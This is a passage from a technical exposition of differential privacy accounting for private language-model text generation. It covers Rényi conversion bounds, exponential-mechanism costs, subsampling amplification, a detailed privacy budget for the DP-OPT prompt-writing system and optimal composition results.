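The first term grows with the order and the second shrinks, so the best order lies somewhere in between. For a text with total ρ under zCDP, R(α) = ρα, and the best order is 1 + √(ln(1/δ)/ρ). Substituting it gives the simple conversion in Bun and Steinke:

ε = ρ + 2√(ρ · ln(1/δ)).

The first term is the average loss, and the second is √(2 ln(1/δ)) standard deviations of a normal variable with variance 2ρ.

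The simple conversion, like the proof of advanced composition, counts the full probability of every text whose loss exceeds ε. Counting only the exact fraction, 1 − e^(ε−L), multiplies the bound on δ by

(1/(α − 1)) · (1 − 1/α)^α,

which is about 0.10 at order 4.15. Solving for ε then gives the sharper conversion:

ε = R(α) + ln((α − 1)/α) − (ln δ + ln α)/(α − 1).

Canonne, Kamath and Steinke (2020), in *The Discrete Gaussian for Differential Privacy*, used this bound to convert zCDP totals, choosing the order that gave the best result. They note that another group had recently proved it independently. *Hypothesis Testing Interpretations and Renyi Differential Privacy* (2019) had already derived the same formula at each order by studying which pairs of error rates a Rényi bound allows. *Formalization of Rényi Differential Privacy in Isabelle/HOL* (2026) contains machine-verified proofs of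 Mironov's conversion, this sharper one and a further refinement by Asoodeh and colleagues.

*Gaussian DP for Reporting Differential Privacy Guarantees in Machine Learning* (2025) describes a simple workflow in which an analyst composes the Rényi bounds and then converts the total, but notes that the conversion is always lossy and that numerical methods that skip it can give tighter totals. Part of the loss occurs because accountants normally use only orders above 1. *Optimal conversion from Rényi Differential Privacy to f-Differential Privacy* (2026) explains that orders between 0 and 1 also carry information, and that leaving them out weakens the result even for plain Gaussian noise.

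### What one token costs

The total privacy bound is only as tight as the Rényi curve used for each token. For private token selection, three curves are available, and two of them follow from the same short argument.

Suppose that, for a given pair of datasets and given preceding text, a token's privacy loss L always lies in an interval of width w and has average μ. By Hoeffding's lemma, the average of e^(λ(L−μ)) is at most e^(λ²w²/8) for any real λ.

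First take λ = −1. The average of e^(−L) under P is the sum of P · (Q/P) over all tokens, which is 1. The left side of the lemma is therefore e^μ, and so μ is at most w²/8. Then take λ = α − 1. Taking logarithms and dividing by α − 1 gives a divergence of at most μ + (α − 1)w²/8. Combining the two results,

D_α ≤ α · w²/8.

So the token satisfies zCDP with ρ = w²/8, and its cost depends on the square of the width.

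If we know only that the choice satisfies ε0-differential privacy, its losses lie between −ε0 and ε0, a width of 2ε0, which gives ρ = ε0²/2. Bun and Steinke proved this bound differently, by replacing the mechanism with one that has only two possible losses. Steinke later found that the smallest ρ that covers every such choice is ε0 · tanh(ε0/2), the average loss of randomised response.

For the exponential mechanism, the bounded range property confines the privacy loss to an interval of width ε0 rather than 2ε0. Cesar and Rogers proved in *Bounding, Concentrating, and Truncating* that the corresponding ρ is ε0²/8, a quarter of its value for width 2ε0.

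The two losses in the "insulin" example, 0.095 and −0.025, both lie within 0.1 of zero, so a general mechanism with ε0 = 0.1 could produce them, but they are 0.12 apart, which is too far for the narrower interval of an exponential mechanism with the same ε0. If "insulin" has probability 0.20 without the record, the exponential mechanism can raise it to at most 0.2165.

The bound ε0²/8 is exact only in the limit of small ε0. Harrison and Manurangsi (2025), in *Exact zCDP Characterizations for Fundamental Differentially Private Mechanisms*, found the smallest ρ that covers every mechanism whose losses lie in an interval of width ε0:

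ρ = ε0/(e^ε0 − 1) + ln((e^ε0 − 1)/ε0) − 1.

Their proof first finds the worst mechanism. For any mechanism with this width, they replace each probability ratio by a random choice between the two extreme ratios, with the same average. This can only raise the divergence, because x^α is a convex function. The worst case is therefore a choice between two tokens, one with the highest loss in the interval and one with the lowest. What remains is to find the position of the interval around zero that gives the largest divergence. Doing so gives the exact curve at each order:

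r(α) = 1/(α − 1) · ln[ (e^(αε0) − 1)^α · (α(e^(αε0) − e^ε0)/(α − 1))^(1−α) / (α(e^ε0 − 1)) ].

The new value of ρ is the limit of this curve as α approaches 1, which is the largest possible average loss. *Bounding, Concentrating, and Truncating* already contained that limit. The main contribution of the 2025 proof, and the harder part, is showing that the curve divided by α never exceeds that limit at higher orders.

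The table compares the three values of ρ for one token. An ε0 of 10 corresponds to the earlier case of a single document with nothing to average over.

| ε0 | Any ε0-private choice (ε0²/2) | Exponential mechanism (ε0²/8) | Exponential mechanism, exact |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.0050 | 0.00125 | 0.00125 |
| 0.8 | 0.320 | 0.0800 | 0.0793 |
| 1.8 | 1.62 | 0.405 | 0.388 |
| 10 | 50 | 12.5 | 6.70 |

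With a batch of a hundred prompts, ε0 is small and the exact formula changes ρ by about one part in seven thousand. At ε0 = 10 it almost halves ρ. Even so, a system with that much privacy loss per token can generate few tokens before the total loss is too large, whichever formula is used.

Knowing the mechanism does not always help this much. Harrison and Manurangsi also derive the exact ρ for releasing a number with Laplace noise, which is ε0 + e^(−ε0) − 1. At ε0 = 0.1 this is 0.0048, only 3% below the generic value. The fourfold reduction applies to mechanisms with bounded range, so a text generator that chooses its tokens in some other way needs its own analysis.

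### The running example in full

The next table completes the running example, with ε0 = 0.1, δ0 = 0 and a total δ of 10^-6. The first two Rényi columns use the simple conversion and the last uses the sharper one, each at the order that gives the smallest ε.

| Tokens (m) | Plain sum | Advanced composition | Rényi, generic curve | Rényi, bounded-range curve | Bounded-range curve, sharper conversion |
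|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 1.77 | 1.71 | 0.84 | 0.70 |
| 100 | 10 | 6.31 | 5.76 | 2.75 | 2.42 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 27.1 | 21.6 | 9.56 | 8.85 |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 157.7 | 102.6 | 38.8 | 37.4 |

Rényi accounting with the generic curve gives nearly the same totals as advanced composition for short texts, but its total is about a fifth lower at a thousand tokens and a third lower at ten thousand. The formulas explain the gap. With ρ = mε0²/2, the simple conversion becomes

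ε = m · ε0²/2 + ε0 · √(2m · ln(1/δ)).

The second term is the deviation term of the 2010 theorem. The first is about half of the theorem's mean term, because the 2010 proof's bound on the average loss is looser by a factor of two. Advanced composition with the sharper mean term gives 21.6 at a thousand tokens, and so does this formula. If only ε0 is known, Rényi accounting therefore improves on that version of the older theorem only through the sharper conversion. With the generic curve, that conversion lowers 21.6 only slightly, to 20.6.

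The large drop, from 21.6 to 9.56, comes from knowing that the mechanism is exponential. Replacing ε0²/2 with ε0²/8 halves the deviation term and divides the mean term by four. Durfee and Rogers's formula, which gives 13.3, also halves the deviation term but keeps the generic mean term of mε0²/2, so the further drop to 9.56 comes from the smaller average loss. The converted ε depends on the mechanism only through the total ρ, so dividing each token's ρ by four also lets the same ε cover four times as many tokens.

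With these savings, an observer who started out 50% sure that a record was present can be at most 92% sure after reading a hundred tokens, apart from the allowance for δ. Under advanced composition, the limit is 99.8%. At a thousand tokens, the total ε is 8.85, just under the limit of ten that Ponomareva and colleagues call reasonable, but it still allows near certainty about a single record in the worst case. The bounded-range curve with the simple conversion needs eight tokens to beat the plain sum, while advanced composition needs 35.

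At this ε0, the exact curve from Harrison and Manurangsi lowers the total only slightly, from 0.70 to 0.65 for ten tokens and from 8.85 to 8.84 for a thousand. The reduction is larger for short texts because the straight line αε0²/8 overstates the exact curve more at high orders, and the best order is about 36 for ten tokens but about 4 for a thousand.

The choice of orders also matters slightly. Mironov tracked up to a hundred rounds of a mixture of randomised response, Laplace noise and Gaussian noise, once with the best of all orders and once with the best of only thirteen, and the bounds were nearly identical. The thirteen orders lie close together between 1.5 and 6, double from 8 to 64, and end with infinity. In the running example, they give 8.86 instead of 8.85 for a thousand tokens, but 2.54 instead of 2.42 for a hundred, because the best order there is about 10.6, which falls in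 the gap between 8 and 16. A denser list takes almost no extra computation. Including infinity ensures that the reported bound never exceeds the plain sum, which is the total at that order.

Converting too early increases ε much more. Suppose the thousand tokens make up ten synthetic notes of a hundred tokens each, all generated from the same hundred records, and the operator converts after every note with δ = 10^-7. Each note then has an ε of 2.65, and adding the ten gives 26.5 at a total δ of 10^-6. Advanced composition cannot reduce this sum, because it improves on simple addition only when each ε is below ln 2. Keeping the ten Rényi totals, adding them and converting once gives 8.85. If an operator publishes only an (ε, δ) pair for each note, anyone who later adds them up gets the worse figure, so it is worth recording ρ or the whole Rényi curve as well.

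### One bound proved by both methods

*Auditing Privacy in Multi-Tenant RAG under Account Collusion* (Burnat, 2026) applies both methods to services that answer questions by searching a customer's private documents and passing the best matches to a language model. The service adds Gaussian noise to the similarity scores before it picks the matches, and promises each user account an (ε, δ) guarantee over a fixed number of queries. An attacker can open several accounts and pool the answers, so Burnat asks how much privacy k such accounts can use up together.

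Each account's queries correspond to the tokens in the running example. Burnat shows that k cooperating accounts with n queries each are no more powerful than one user who makes kn queries and chooses each after seeing the earlier answers, so the problem is ordinary composition with m = kn. If each account is promised ε = 1 and δ = 10^-6 over 10,000 queries, a single query can have an ε of only about 0.0019.

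With advanced composition, the joint ε is at most √k times the per-account ε, plus a remainder proportional to k. Rényi accounting gives the same leading term and a remainder a quarter as large. For ten accounts promised ε = 1 each, the leading term is 3.16, and the remainder is 0.72 with advanced composition and 0.18 with Rényi accounting. For fifty accounts, the leading term is 7.07, and the remainders are 3.6 and 0.9. Rényi accounting also gives a smaller total δ, because Gaussian noise has a finite Rényi bound at every order, so there are no per-query failure probabilities to add up.

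Half of the improvement in the remainder comes only from rounding in Burnat's first proof. The proof replaces e^x − 1 with 2x, although e^x − 1 is almost exactly x when x is 0.0019. Without that step, the remainders differ by a factor of two, as do the mean terms in the running example.

The two proofs also assume different amounts of noise, which matters more than the remainder. Advanced composition needs an ε and a δ for each query, and the standard way to get them from Gaussian noise multiplies the noise by √(2 ln(1.25/δ_q)), where δ_q is the failure probability of one query. With 10,000 queries per account, that factor is about 6.8. Burnat's formula for the noise includes it, but the Rényi proof leaves it out. If the Rényi calculation uses the noise that the first proof requires, the joint ε for ten accounts is about 0.47 instead of 3.3. The close agreement between the two bounds therefore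 understates how much Rényi accounting can improve the bound for this system. Here, too, most of the gain comes from using the actual distribution of the noise instead of a per-step summary.

However, the growth with √k is real, not just a feature of the bounds. Burnat simulated an attack in which every account repeats the same query and the attacker averages the noisy scores to decide whether a certain document is in the index. With ε = 4 per account, increasing the number of accounts from one to twenty multiplied the attacker's advantage over guessing by about 4.5, which is √20. Even with twenty accounts, the advantage was modest. The attacker ranked an index containing the document above one without it 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

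## A complete account for one system: DP-OPT

DP-OPT, which Hong and colleagues published in December 2023, uses a language model to write a short instruction from private records and chooses every token privately. Its ε0 is large for a single token, between 0.8 and 1.8, so how the privacy losses add up determines whether the system can write anything.

DP-OPT's released code uses outdated models. It writes prompts with Vicuna-7b, an open model from 2023, and tests them on text-davinci-003, which OpenAI has since withdrawn. The method doesn't depend on either model, and the accounting would be the same with newer ones.

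A company that wants a commercial cloud model to classify new text could put labelled examples in the prompt, but the model's provider would then see them. With DP-OPT, a smaller model on the company's own machines reads the examples and writes an instruction of at most 50 tokens, which the company sends to the provider instead. Differential privacy's post-processing property lets the company reuse that instruction for any number of questions without further privacy loss. On four text-classification tasks, Hong and colleagues found that prompts written by Vicuna-7b performed competitively with a non-private baseline that put examples directly in GPT-3.5's prompt.

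### How DP-OPT chooses a token

For each token, the system takes these steps.

1. It draws a fresh random sample of the records, including each one independently with probability q. This is called Poisson sampling.
2. It splits the sample into disjoint groups and builds one prompt from each group, ending with the instruction written so far.
3. The model proposes a next token for each prompt, and each proposal counts as one vote.
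4. A private selection rule called LimitedDomain picks a token from the vote counts or returns "no answer". After a "no answer", the system tries once more.

A record belongs to at most one group, so it can change at most one vote. Voting therefore limits a record's influence without the clipping that systems need when they average logits.

Durfee and Rogers designed LimitedDomain for questions such as which articles a site's users read most, where nobody can list every possible answer in advance. It looks only at the highest counts, ten of them in DP-OPT, and compares them with a threshold. With h₁₁ as the eleventh-highest count, the threshold is

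h₁₁ + 1 + ln(10/δ0)/ε0.

The rule adds Gumbel noise to the ten counts and to the threshold. It returns the token with the highest noisy count, or "no answer" if the noisy threshold is higher. Adding Gumbel noise and taking the maximum is equivalent to the exponential mechanism, so LimitedDomain is an exponential mechanism over eleven options.

On SST-2, a dataset of film-review phrases labelled positive or negative, the released command sets ε0 = 1.8 and δ0 = 5 × 10^-7. The threshold is then 10.3 votes above the eleventh-highest count.

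### Where δ0 comes from

A token may make the top ten only when a certain record is in the sample. Without that record, the rule can never return the token, so if the token appears, the privacy loss is infinite. The threshold exists to make this case rare.

Such a token had a count of at most h₁₁ without the record, so its count with the record is at most h₁₁ + 1. This is at least ln(10/δ0)/ε0 votes below the threshold, so the exponential mechanism makes the token at most δ0/10 times as likely as "no answer". There are at most ten such tokens, so the chance that the rule returns any of them is at most δ0.

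DP-OPT could have avoided δ0 by running the ordinary exponential mechanism over the whole vocabulary, which is known in advance. With Vicuna's vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, ε0 = 1.8 and the same noise, a token would need about 5.8 votes to be as likely as all the tokens without votes combined. Under LimitedDomain, a token needs 10.3 votes to be as likely as "no answer". LimitedDomain is better when the groups disagree, because it usually returns nothing, while the ordinary mechanism would write a random word into the instruction.

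### Carrying δ0 through a Rényi account

Ordinary Rényi differential privacy does not allow an infinite loss, even with a tiny probability, so LimitedDomain does not satisfy it. Hong and colleagues use a relaxed version called approximate Rényi differential privacy. A procedure satisfies it with parameters δ0 and r at order α if, for any two neighbouring datasets, there is an event for each dataset with probability at least 1 − δ0 such that, given those events, the Rényi divergence of order α between the two output distributions is at most r in both directions. For LimitedDomain, the event is that it returns an output it could also have returned from the neighbouring dataset.

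Steinke proves a composition result of this kind by splitting each step's output distribution into a well-behaved part with weight 1 − δ0 and an arbitrary part with weight δ0. The probability that all m steps draw from their well-behaved parts is (1 − δ0)^m, and in that case the privacy losses add as usual. The probability that at least one step draws from its arbitrary part is 1 − (1 − δ0)^m, which is at most mδ0.

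An accountant for DP-OPT therefore keeps two totals, the Rényi curve and mδ0. At the end, it converts the curve into an ε by allowing a failure probability δ′, then adds mδ0 to δ′. The whole text satisfies (ε, mδ0 + δ′)-differential privacy.

### The two analyses without sampling

Hong and colleagues calculated the privacy budget in their experiments with their Rényi accountant, which they say allows more tokens than advanced composition. The accountant bounds each token's Rényi divergence at order α by αε0²/2, which holds for any ε0-private choice. But LimitedDomain is a form of exponential mechanism, so the smaller bound for bounded-range mechanisms, αε0²/8, also applies.

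The next table applies each method to 50 private selections at the published values of ε0, as if every selection used all the records. The totals come from the formulas above, with δ′ = 10^-5 and the simple conversion, not from Hong and colleagues. They leave out mδ0.

| ε0 | Plain sum | Advanced composition | Rényi, ε0²/2 curve | Rényi, bounded-range curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 40 | 76 | 43 | 18 |
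| 1.6 | 80 | 371 | 118 | 43 |
| 1.8 | 90 | 516 | 142 | 51 |

All three values of ε0 are above ln 2, so advanced composition gives a larger total than the plain sum. Rényi accounting with the generic curve doesn't improve on the plain sum either. Only the bounded-range curve does, and its best total, 18, is still more than twice the target of ε = 8 in the released command. Better composition alone could not have kept 50 tokens within that target at these settings.

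### What sampling does to the cost

The calculation so far leaves out the random sample. A record that is not in the sample cannot affect the token, and an observer doesn't know which records the sample contained. This reduces the privacy loss, an effect called amplification by subsampling.

Take one token, and let p0 be its probability when a certain record is not in the sample and p1 its probability when it is. If the record is in the dataset, the token's overall probability is (1 − q)·p0 + q·p1. If it is not, the probability is p0. Since p1 is at most e^ε0 times p0, the ratio is at most 1 + q(e^ε0 − 1). The sampled step therefore satisfies differential privacy with

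ε = ln(1 + q(e^ε0 − 1)) and δ = q·δ0.

Steinke gives this result for any sampling scheme in which leaving out one record does not affect how the others are chosen. *Privacy Amplification by Subsampling* (2018) uses one method to derive bounds of this type for several sampling schemes, starting from the same observation that the output distribution is a mixture.

SST-2 has about 67,000 training records, and DP-OPT samples about 1.54% of them, or roughly a thousand, for each token. The formula lowers the bound on the privacy loss per token from 1.8 to 0.075. The loss in the other direction is even smaller in magnitude, at −0.013, because a token's probability can fall to no less than 1 − q(1 − e^-ε0) times its original value.

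The reduction depends on both ε0 and the size of the dataset. At a sampling rate of 1.54%, an ε0 of 0.1 falls to 0.0016, a factor of 62, and an ε0 of 1.8 falls by a factor of 24, but an ε0 of 10 falls only to 5.8. Sampling a thousand records from a dataset of 5,000 gives a rate of 20%, at which an ε0 of 1.8 falls only to 0.70.

A Rényi accountant has to amplify a whole curve. *Subsampled Rényi Differential Privacy and Analytical Moments Accountant* (2018) gave the first bound that works for any mechanism with a known Rényi curve. Earlier bounds of this type covered only Gaussian noise. For Poisson sampling, Steinke gives a tight version. If one unsampled step has the curve r(k), the sampled step has, at each whole-number order α,

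r_q(α) = 1/(α − 1) · ln[ (1 − q)^(α−1) · (1 + (α − 1)q) + Σ C(α, k) · (1 − q)^(α−k) · q^k · e^((k−1)·r(k)) ],

where the sum runs over k from 2 to α and C(α, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from α. At order 2, this simplifies to ln(1 + q²(e^r(2) − 1)). When r is small, the sampled curve is about q² times the original one, so sampling 1% of the records cuts the Rényi cost by a factor of about ten thousand. In the converted ε, which grows roughly with the square root of the Rényi cost, that is a factor of about a hundred.

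The table applies these methods to the SST-2 settings, again with δ′ = 10^-5. The plain sum and advanced composition start from the amplified value of 0.075. The Rényi columns use Steinke's formula and the sharper conversion, at whole-number orders. The three rows cover one 50-token instruction without retries, the same instruction if every token needs its retry, and forty such instructions without retries.

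| Private selections | Plain sum | Advanced composition | Rényi, ε0²/2 curve | Rényi, bounded-range curve | Total of q·δ0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 3.7 | 2.8 | 6.7 | 0.70 | 3.8 × 10^-7 |
| 100 | 7.5 | 4.2 | 8.5 | 0.92 | 7.7 × 10^-7 |
| 2,000 | 149 | 27.6 | 21.7 | 3.75 | 1.5 × 10^-5 |

With sampling, even the plain sum of the per-token losses for a 50-token instruction is below the target of 8. Advanced composition helps again because the per-token loss of 0.075 is far below ln 2, and it gives a total about a quarter smaller than the plain sum.

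Surprisingly, the ε0²/2 column is worse than simple addition at 50 selections. The cause is the factor e^((k−1)·r(k)) in Steinke's formula. At order 4, the generic curve gives r(4) = 6.48, so this factor is about 280 million, which more than cancels a q⁴ of 5.6 × 10^-8. The accountant is left with low orders such as 3, where the conversion adds a large amount to ε. But the Rényi divergence of any ε0-differentially private choice is at most ε0, which is 1.8 here. Capping the generic curve at 1.8 gives a total ε of 1.1 for the same 50 tokens.

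The bounded-range column also uses this cap and gives ε = 0.70. The algorithm and its noise are the same as for the 6.7 figure, and only the description of one selection has changed. If an observer starts out 50% sure that a record is present, a target of ε = 8 allows them to become 99.97% sure, while ε = 0.70 limits them to 67%, apart from the allowance for δ.

### The failure probability sets its own limit on length

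Hong and colleagues set the total δ to one divided by the number of records, which is about 1.5 × 10^-5 for SST-2. If every selection adds the full δ0 of 5 × 10^-7, the δ budget runs out after about 30 selections. That is fewer than the instruction's maximum of 50 tokens, and it leaves nothing for δ′. Neither advanced composition nor a Rényi accountant can relax this limit, because under both the δ0 terms add up linearly in the number of selections m. Durfee and Rogers's theorem for repeated calls to LimitedDomain adds 2δ0 per call, which would halve the limit to about 15 selections.

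Sampling solves most of this problem too. *Privacy-Preserving In-Context Learning for Large Language Models* (2023), which describes a related system for answering questions from private examples, includes a theorem that Poisson sampling reduces the δ of an approximate Rényi guarantee to qδ. For LimitedDomain, this is because the two lists of ten tokens can differ only if the record is in the sample, which happens with probability q. The δ per selection falls to 7.7 × 10^-9, and the limit rises from 30 selections to about 1,950. If δ′ = 10^-5 also comes out of the budget, the limit is about 650.

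An operator can also choose a smaller δ0. Dividing δ0 by ten makes the limit ten times as long and raises the threshold by ln(10)/1.8, or about 1.3 votes, because the threshold depends on the logarithm of δ0. That increase is small in a vote with a couple of hundred groups.

### Counting every selection

Retries count toward m, and each adds as much privacy loss as a first attempt. Durfee and Rogers's "pay-what-you-get" theorem gives a smaller privacy loss when LimitedDomain returns fewer items than requested, but it does not help when each call requests one token, because "no answer" is also an output and reveals information about the votes. A guarantee stated in advance for 50 tokens with one retry each must therefore cover 100 selections.

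The number of candidate prompts matters more. The command that Hong and colleagues published for SST-2 requests forty prompts of up to 50 tokens, with a target ε of 8. If the system generates all forty at full length and keeps the best, composition has to count 2,000 selections, because the choice of a winner depends on all of them. With the bounded-range curve, the total ε is 3.75, which is within the target, but the δ0 terms alone add up to slightly more than the whole δ budget, even after amplification. With the generic curve, the total ε is 21.7. A guarantee of ε = 8 for one instruction therefore doesn't establish the same guarantee for a search over forty, and readers need to know which of the two the budget covers.

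The same command sets aside 1% of the training records, about 670, which a system can use to compare the candidates. That comparison must also be private, but its privacy loss does not add to the loss from writing the prompts, because no record is in both sets. Each record gets the guarantee of the set it belongs to, and the overall guarantee is the weaker of the two.

### Where the sampling argument can fail

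Amplification magnifies mistakes in ε0 because the formula contains e^ε0. Voting systems are prone to understating ε0, since a changed vote raises one count and lowers another. Durfee and Rogers assume that adding a person can only raise counts, each by at most 1, and under that assumption Gumbel noise of scale 1/ε0 is enough. *Privacy-Preserving In-Context Learning for Large Language Models* allows for changed votes in its own voting scheme by using a sensitivity of √2 instead of 1 for the vote counts. To allow for them, LimitedDomain needs noise of scale 2/ε0 and a threshold margin that accounts for the second count. With a scale of 1/ε0, a selection described as ε0 = 1.8 could have an ε0 of 3.6, and after 1.54% sampling the ε per token would be 0.44 instead of 0.075. The bounded-range figures above assume that the stated ε0 already covers a changed vote.

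*Tight and Practical Privacy Auditing for Differentially Private In-Context Learning* (2025) tested published private methods that put sensitive examples in prompts and found two errors like this. Gaussian noise set by a standard formula let more information leak at large privacy budgets than the theory allowed. One method that averages text embeddings also used the wrong sensitivity when all the records were in a single group, so it added too little noise and violated its stated guarantee.

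The privacy loss also depends on how batches are sampled. Many programs draw batches of a fixed size, or shuffle the data and cut it into batches, but report a privacy loss calculated for Poisson sampling. *Avoiding Pitfalls for Privacy Accounting of Subsampled Mechanisms under Composition* (Lebeda, Regehr and colleagues, 2024) compares Poisson and fixed-size sampling for sums with Gaussian noise, as in private training. With 10,000 steps, a sampling rate of 0.1% and δ = 10^-6, ε is 0.96 for Poisson sampling and 15.26 for fixed-size sampling. Loosening δ to 10^-4 only lowers the second figure to 10.62. In a fixed-size batch, including one record pushes another out, so a sum can move twice as far as when a record is only added, and the noise has to be twice as large.

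This problem affects DP-OPT less than most systems. If the new record replaces the old one in the same group, only one vote changes, as in Poisson sampling. A generator that averages clipped logits has no such protection. If its ε0 was calculated for neighbours that delete a prompt's logits instead of replacing them, switching to fixed-size samples doubles ε0 before amplification.

Lebeda and colleagues also show that adding a record and removing one have to be analysed separately. Their example is a procedure that reports a bit correctly with probability 3/4, run on a sample that includes the deciding record half the time. For a single run, the larger leak always comes from comparing the dataset that contains the record with the one that does not. For two runs, the direction with the larger leak depends on ε. At ε = 0.29, the first comparison needs δ = 0.167 and the reverse needs 0.229,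 while at ε = 0.69 the figures are 0.125 and 0.0625. An accountant that picks the worse direction for a single step and repeats that step can therefore underestimate the total.

Lebeda and colleagues searched a wide range of settings without finding this reversal for Gaussian noise, and they conjecture that it never happens with that noise. Private token selection is closer to their counterexample, so an analysis of it cannot rely on the conjecture. Checking both directions takes little extra computation. Software that tracks the full distribution of the loss can compute both and report the larger ε, and a Rényi accountant can take the larger divergence at each order before adding over tokens.

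Another problem is that the sampling rate q and DP-OPT's target δ are both calculated from the number of records, which is itself private when neighbouring datasets differ by one added or removed record. Lebeda and colleagues treat this number as public, as most work does, but they point out that doing so strictly violates the definition of differential privacy and that there is no agreed way to handle it. One option is to estimate the number privately, which adds a small privacy loss. Another is to fix q and δ in advance using a rough public estimate.

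### The price of a fresh sample

Language models normally store intermediate results for the tokens they have already processed, so each new token takes little extra computation. DP-OPT can't reuse these results across tokens because it draws a new sample of records for each one, and the model has to process the resulting prompts from the beginning. For SST-2, that is about a thousand records per token, or 51,000 for a 50-token instruction, compared with a thousand if the sample stayed the same. Forty candidate instructions would require about two million. Running many of these prompts in parallel shortens the wait but doesn't reduce the total computation.

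Drawing a fresh sample for every token gives a total ε of 0.70 for the 50 selections, but requires about fifty times as much reading as using a single sample. If the system kept one sample for the whole instruction, as generators with a fixed batch do, the final ε would be about 47. The 50 selections would first add up without amplification to about 51, by the bounded-range curve, and sampling would then apply once to that total and subtract only about ln(1/q), or 4.2.

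## How close Rényi accounting comes to the true cost

In the running example, Rényi accounting gives an upper bound of 8.85 on the total ε of a thousand-token text. The true ε in the worst case for private token selection is about 8.3, so at most about 6% of the 8.85 comes from the accounting. A better accountant therefore wouldn't let an operator generate far more text from the same records.

### The smallest valid total

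*The Complexity of Computing the Optimal Composition of Differential Privacy* (Murtagh and Vadhan, 2015) defines the optimal total as the smallest ε for which a whole sequence of steps satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy at a chosen δ. This total depends on what the analyst knows about the steps. If the analyst knows only ε0, the total must hold for every procedure with that ε0. Kairouz and colleagues solved this case exactly.

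Their worst case is randomised response, whose loss is always ε0 or −ε0. After m steps, the total loss depends only on how many of the m losses were positive, so its distribution is that of a number of biased coin tosses. With δ0 = 0, the m steps satisfy ((m − 2i)ε0, δ_i)-differential privacy for every whole number i up to m/2, where

δ_i = Σ C(m, ℓ) · (e^((m−ℓ)ε0) − e^((m−2i+ℓ)ε0)) / (1 + e^ε0)^m

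and the sum runs over ℓ from 0 to i − 1. If δ0 is positive, the total δ is 1 − (1 − δ0)^m · (1 − δ_i), slightly less than the sum mδ0 + δ_i.

For a hundred tokens with ε0 = 0.1, a text with X positive losses has a total loss of 0.2X − 10. At δ = 10^-6, the exact total ε is 4.77. Texts with a total loss above 4.77 have at least 74 positive losses, and their combined probability is 8.6 × 10^-6. Most of them exceed 4.77 only slightly, so under the exact rule they contribute only 10^-6 to δ.

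| Tokens (m) | Advanced composition | Rényi, generic curve, sharper conversion | Exact total for any ε0-private choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6.31 | 5.22 | 4.77 |
| 1,000 | 27.1 | 20.6 | 19.3 |

Rényi accounting gives a total 9% above the exact one at a hundred tokens and 6% above it at a thousand. The exact total is about a quarter below advanced composition at both lengths. Murtagh and Vadhan found reductions of 30–40% in their comparisons. For ten tokens, the exact total is 0.999, almost the same as the plain sum of 1.

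Kairouz and colleagues found mechanisms that reach this total, so no proof that uses only ε0 can give a smaller one. One is the common practice of publishing counts with geometric noise, a whole-number version of Laplace noise. An adversary who chooses each step after seeing the earlier outputs can't raise the total, because randomised response is the worst case at every step, whatever those outputs were.

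### Steps with different costs

A hundred tokens have only 101 possible total losses if every step has the same ε0. If ε0 differs at every step, each combination of positive and negative losses can give its own total, and the exact formula sums over all of them. Fifty tokens have 2^50 combinations, or about 10^15. This could matter for an operator who changes the temperature or the number of prompts from one synthetic note to the next.

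Murtagh and Vadhan proved that this problem is #P-hard, even when every δ is zero and the ε values add up to less than any fixed constant. Approximation is much easier. Their algorithm, adapted from one that counts solutions to packing problems, gets as close to the optimum as the analyst wants, in time that grows roughly with the cube of the number of steps. They built it into a tool that helps researchers divide a privacy budget among several statistics.

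### The exponential mechanism and the cost of adaptivity

The exponential mechanism has a smaller worst case than randomised response because it has bounded range. The upper end of its loss interval, t, can be anywhere from 0 to ε0.

Dong, Durfee and Rogers (2020), in *Optimal Differential Privacy Composition for Exponential Mechanisms and the Cost of Adaptivity*, show that the worst mechanism for a given t has only two outcomes, with losses t and t − ε0. The higher loss occurs with probability

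(1 − e^(t−ε0)) / (1 − e^(−ε0)).

A larger positive loss is therefore less likely. With ε0 = 0.1, a loss of 0.08 has probability 0.21, 0.05 has probability 0.51, and 0.02 has probability 0.81. In a text generator, the positive loss t is close to ε0 if the record makes a few rare tokens more likely, and close to 0 if it raises the probability of tokens that were already common.

If all the selections are fixed in advance, the worst case uses the same t every time. Dong and colleagues prove that only m values of t need checking, so a computer can find the exact total in time proportional to m². For ten tokens of the running example, their formula gives 0.63, and Rényi accounting with the exact curve gives 0.65.

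Text generation is adaptive, however, so t can differ from token to token and depend on what came before. Dong and colleagues picture the total loss as a random walk that an adversary wants to push above ε. After a run of negative losses, the adversary does better with a large t, which gives a rare but big step upwards. After a run of positive ones, a small t is better because it makes another small gain likely. If δ_m(ε) is the smallest valid δ after m selections, and q(t) is the probability of the higher loss, then

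δ_m(ε) = max over t of [ q(t) · δ_(m−1)(ε − t) + (1 − q(t)) · δ_(m−1)(ε + ε0 − t) ].

With two selections at ε0 = 1, one record can change the probability of any event by at most 0.288 if both selections are fixed in advance. If the second can depend on the outcome of the first, the limit is 0.303, about 5% higher. The adversary reaches this limit by starting with t = 0.5, then using t = 0.25 after a positive loss and t = 0.75 after a negative one.

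For four or more selections, Dong and colleagues prove that adaptive choice raises δ at every ε from 0 to (m − 3)ε0, which covers nearly every total an operator would report. This was the first such gap known for mechanisms with fixed privacy parameters. They believe it is small, and their calculations support this for modest values of m, but the formula above takes too long to evaluate for long texts. They also give a bound that is easy to compute and valid for adaptive choices:

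ε = m · (ε0/(1 − e^(−ε0)) − 1 − ln(ε0/(1 − e^(−ε0)))) + ε0 · √(m · ln(1/δ)/2).

For a thousand tokens this is 9.56, the same as Rényi accounting gives with the simple conversion. The exact adaptive total is at most 8.84, the Rényi figure with the exact curve, because that bound also holds for adaptive choices. It is at least the total for selections fixed in advance.

### Accounting with the whole distribution

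A privacy loss distribution (PLD) accountant keeps the full distribution of each step's loss instead of a summary such as ε0 or a Rényi curve. It works in four stages.

1. Find a dominating pair, which is a pair of output distributions whose δ is at least as large, at every ε, as that of any two neighbouring datasets. For generated text, this has to hold after every possible beginning.
2. Work out the distribution of the loss for this pair and place it on a grid of evenly spaced values.
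3. Combine the distributions of all the steps. Losses add, so the distribution of the total is a convolution, the same operation that gives the distribution of the sum of several dice.
4. Read off δ as the average of 1 − e^(ε−L) over all total losses L above ε, and search for the smallest ε that meets the target δ.

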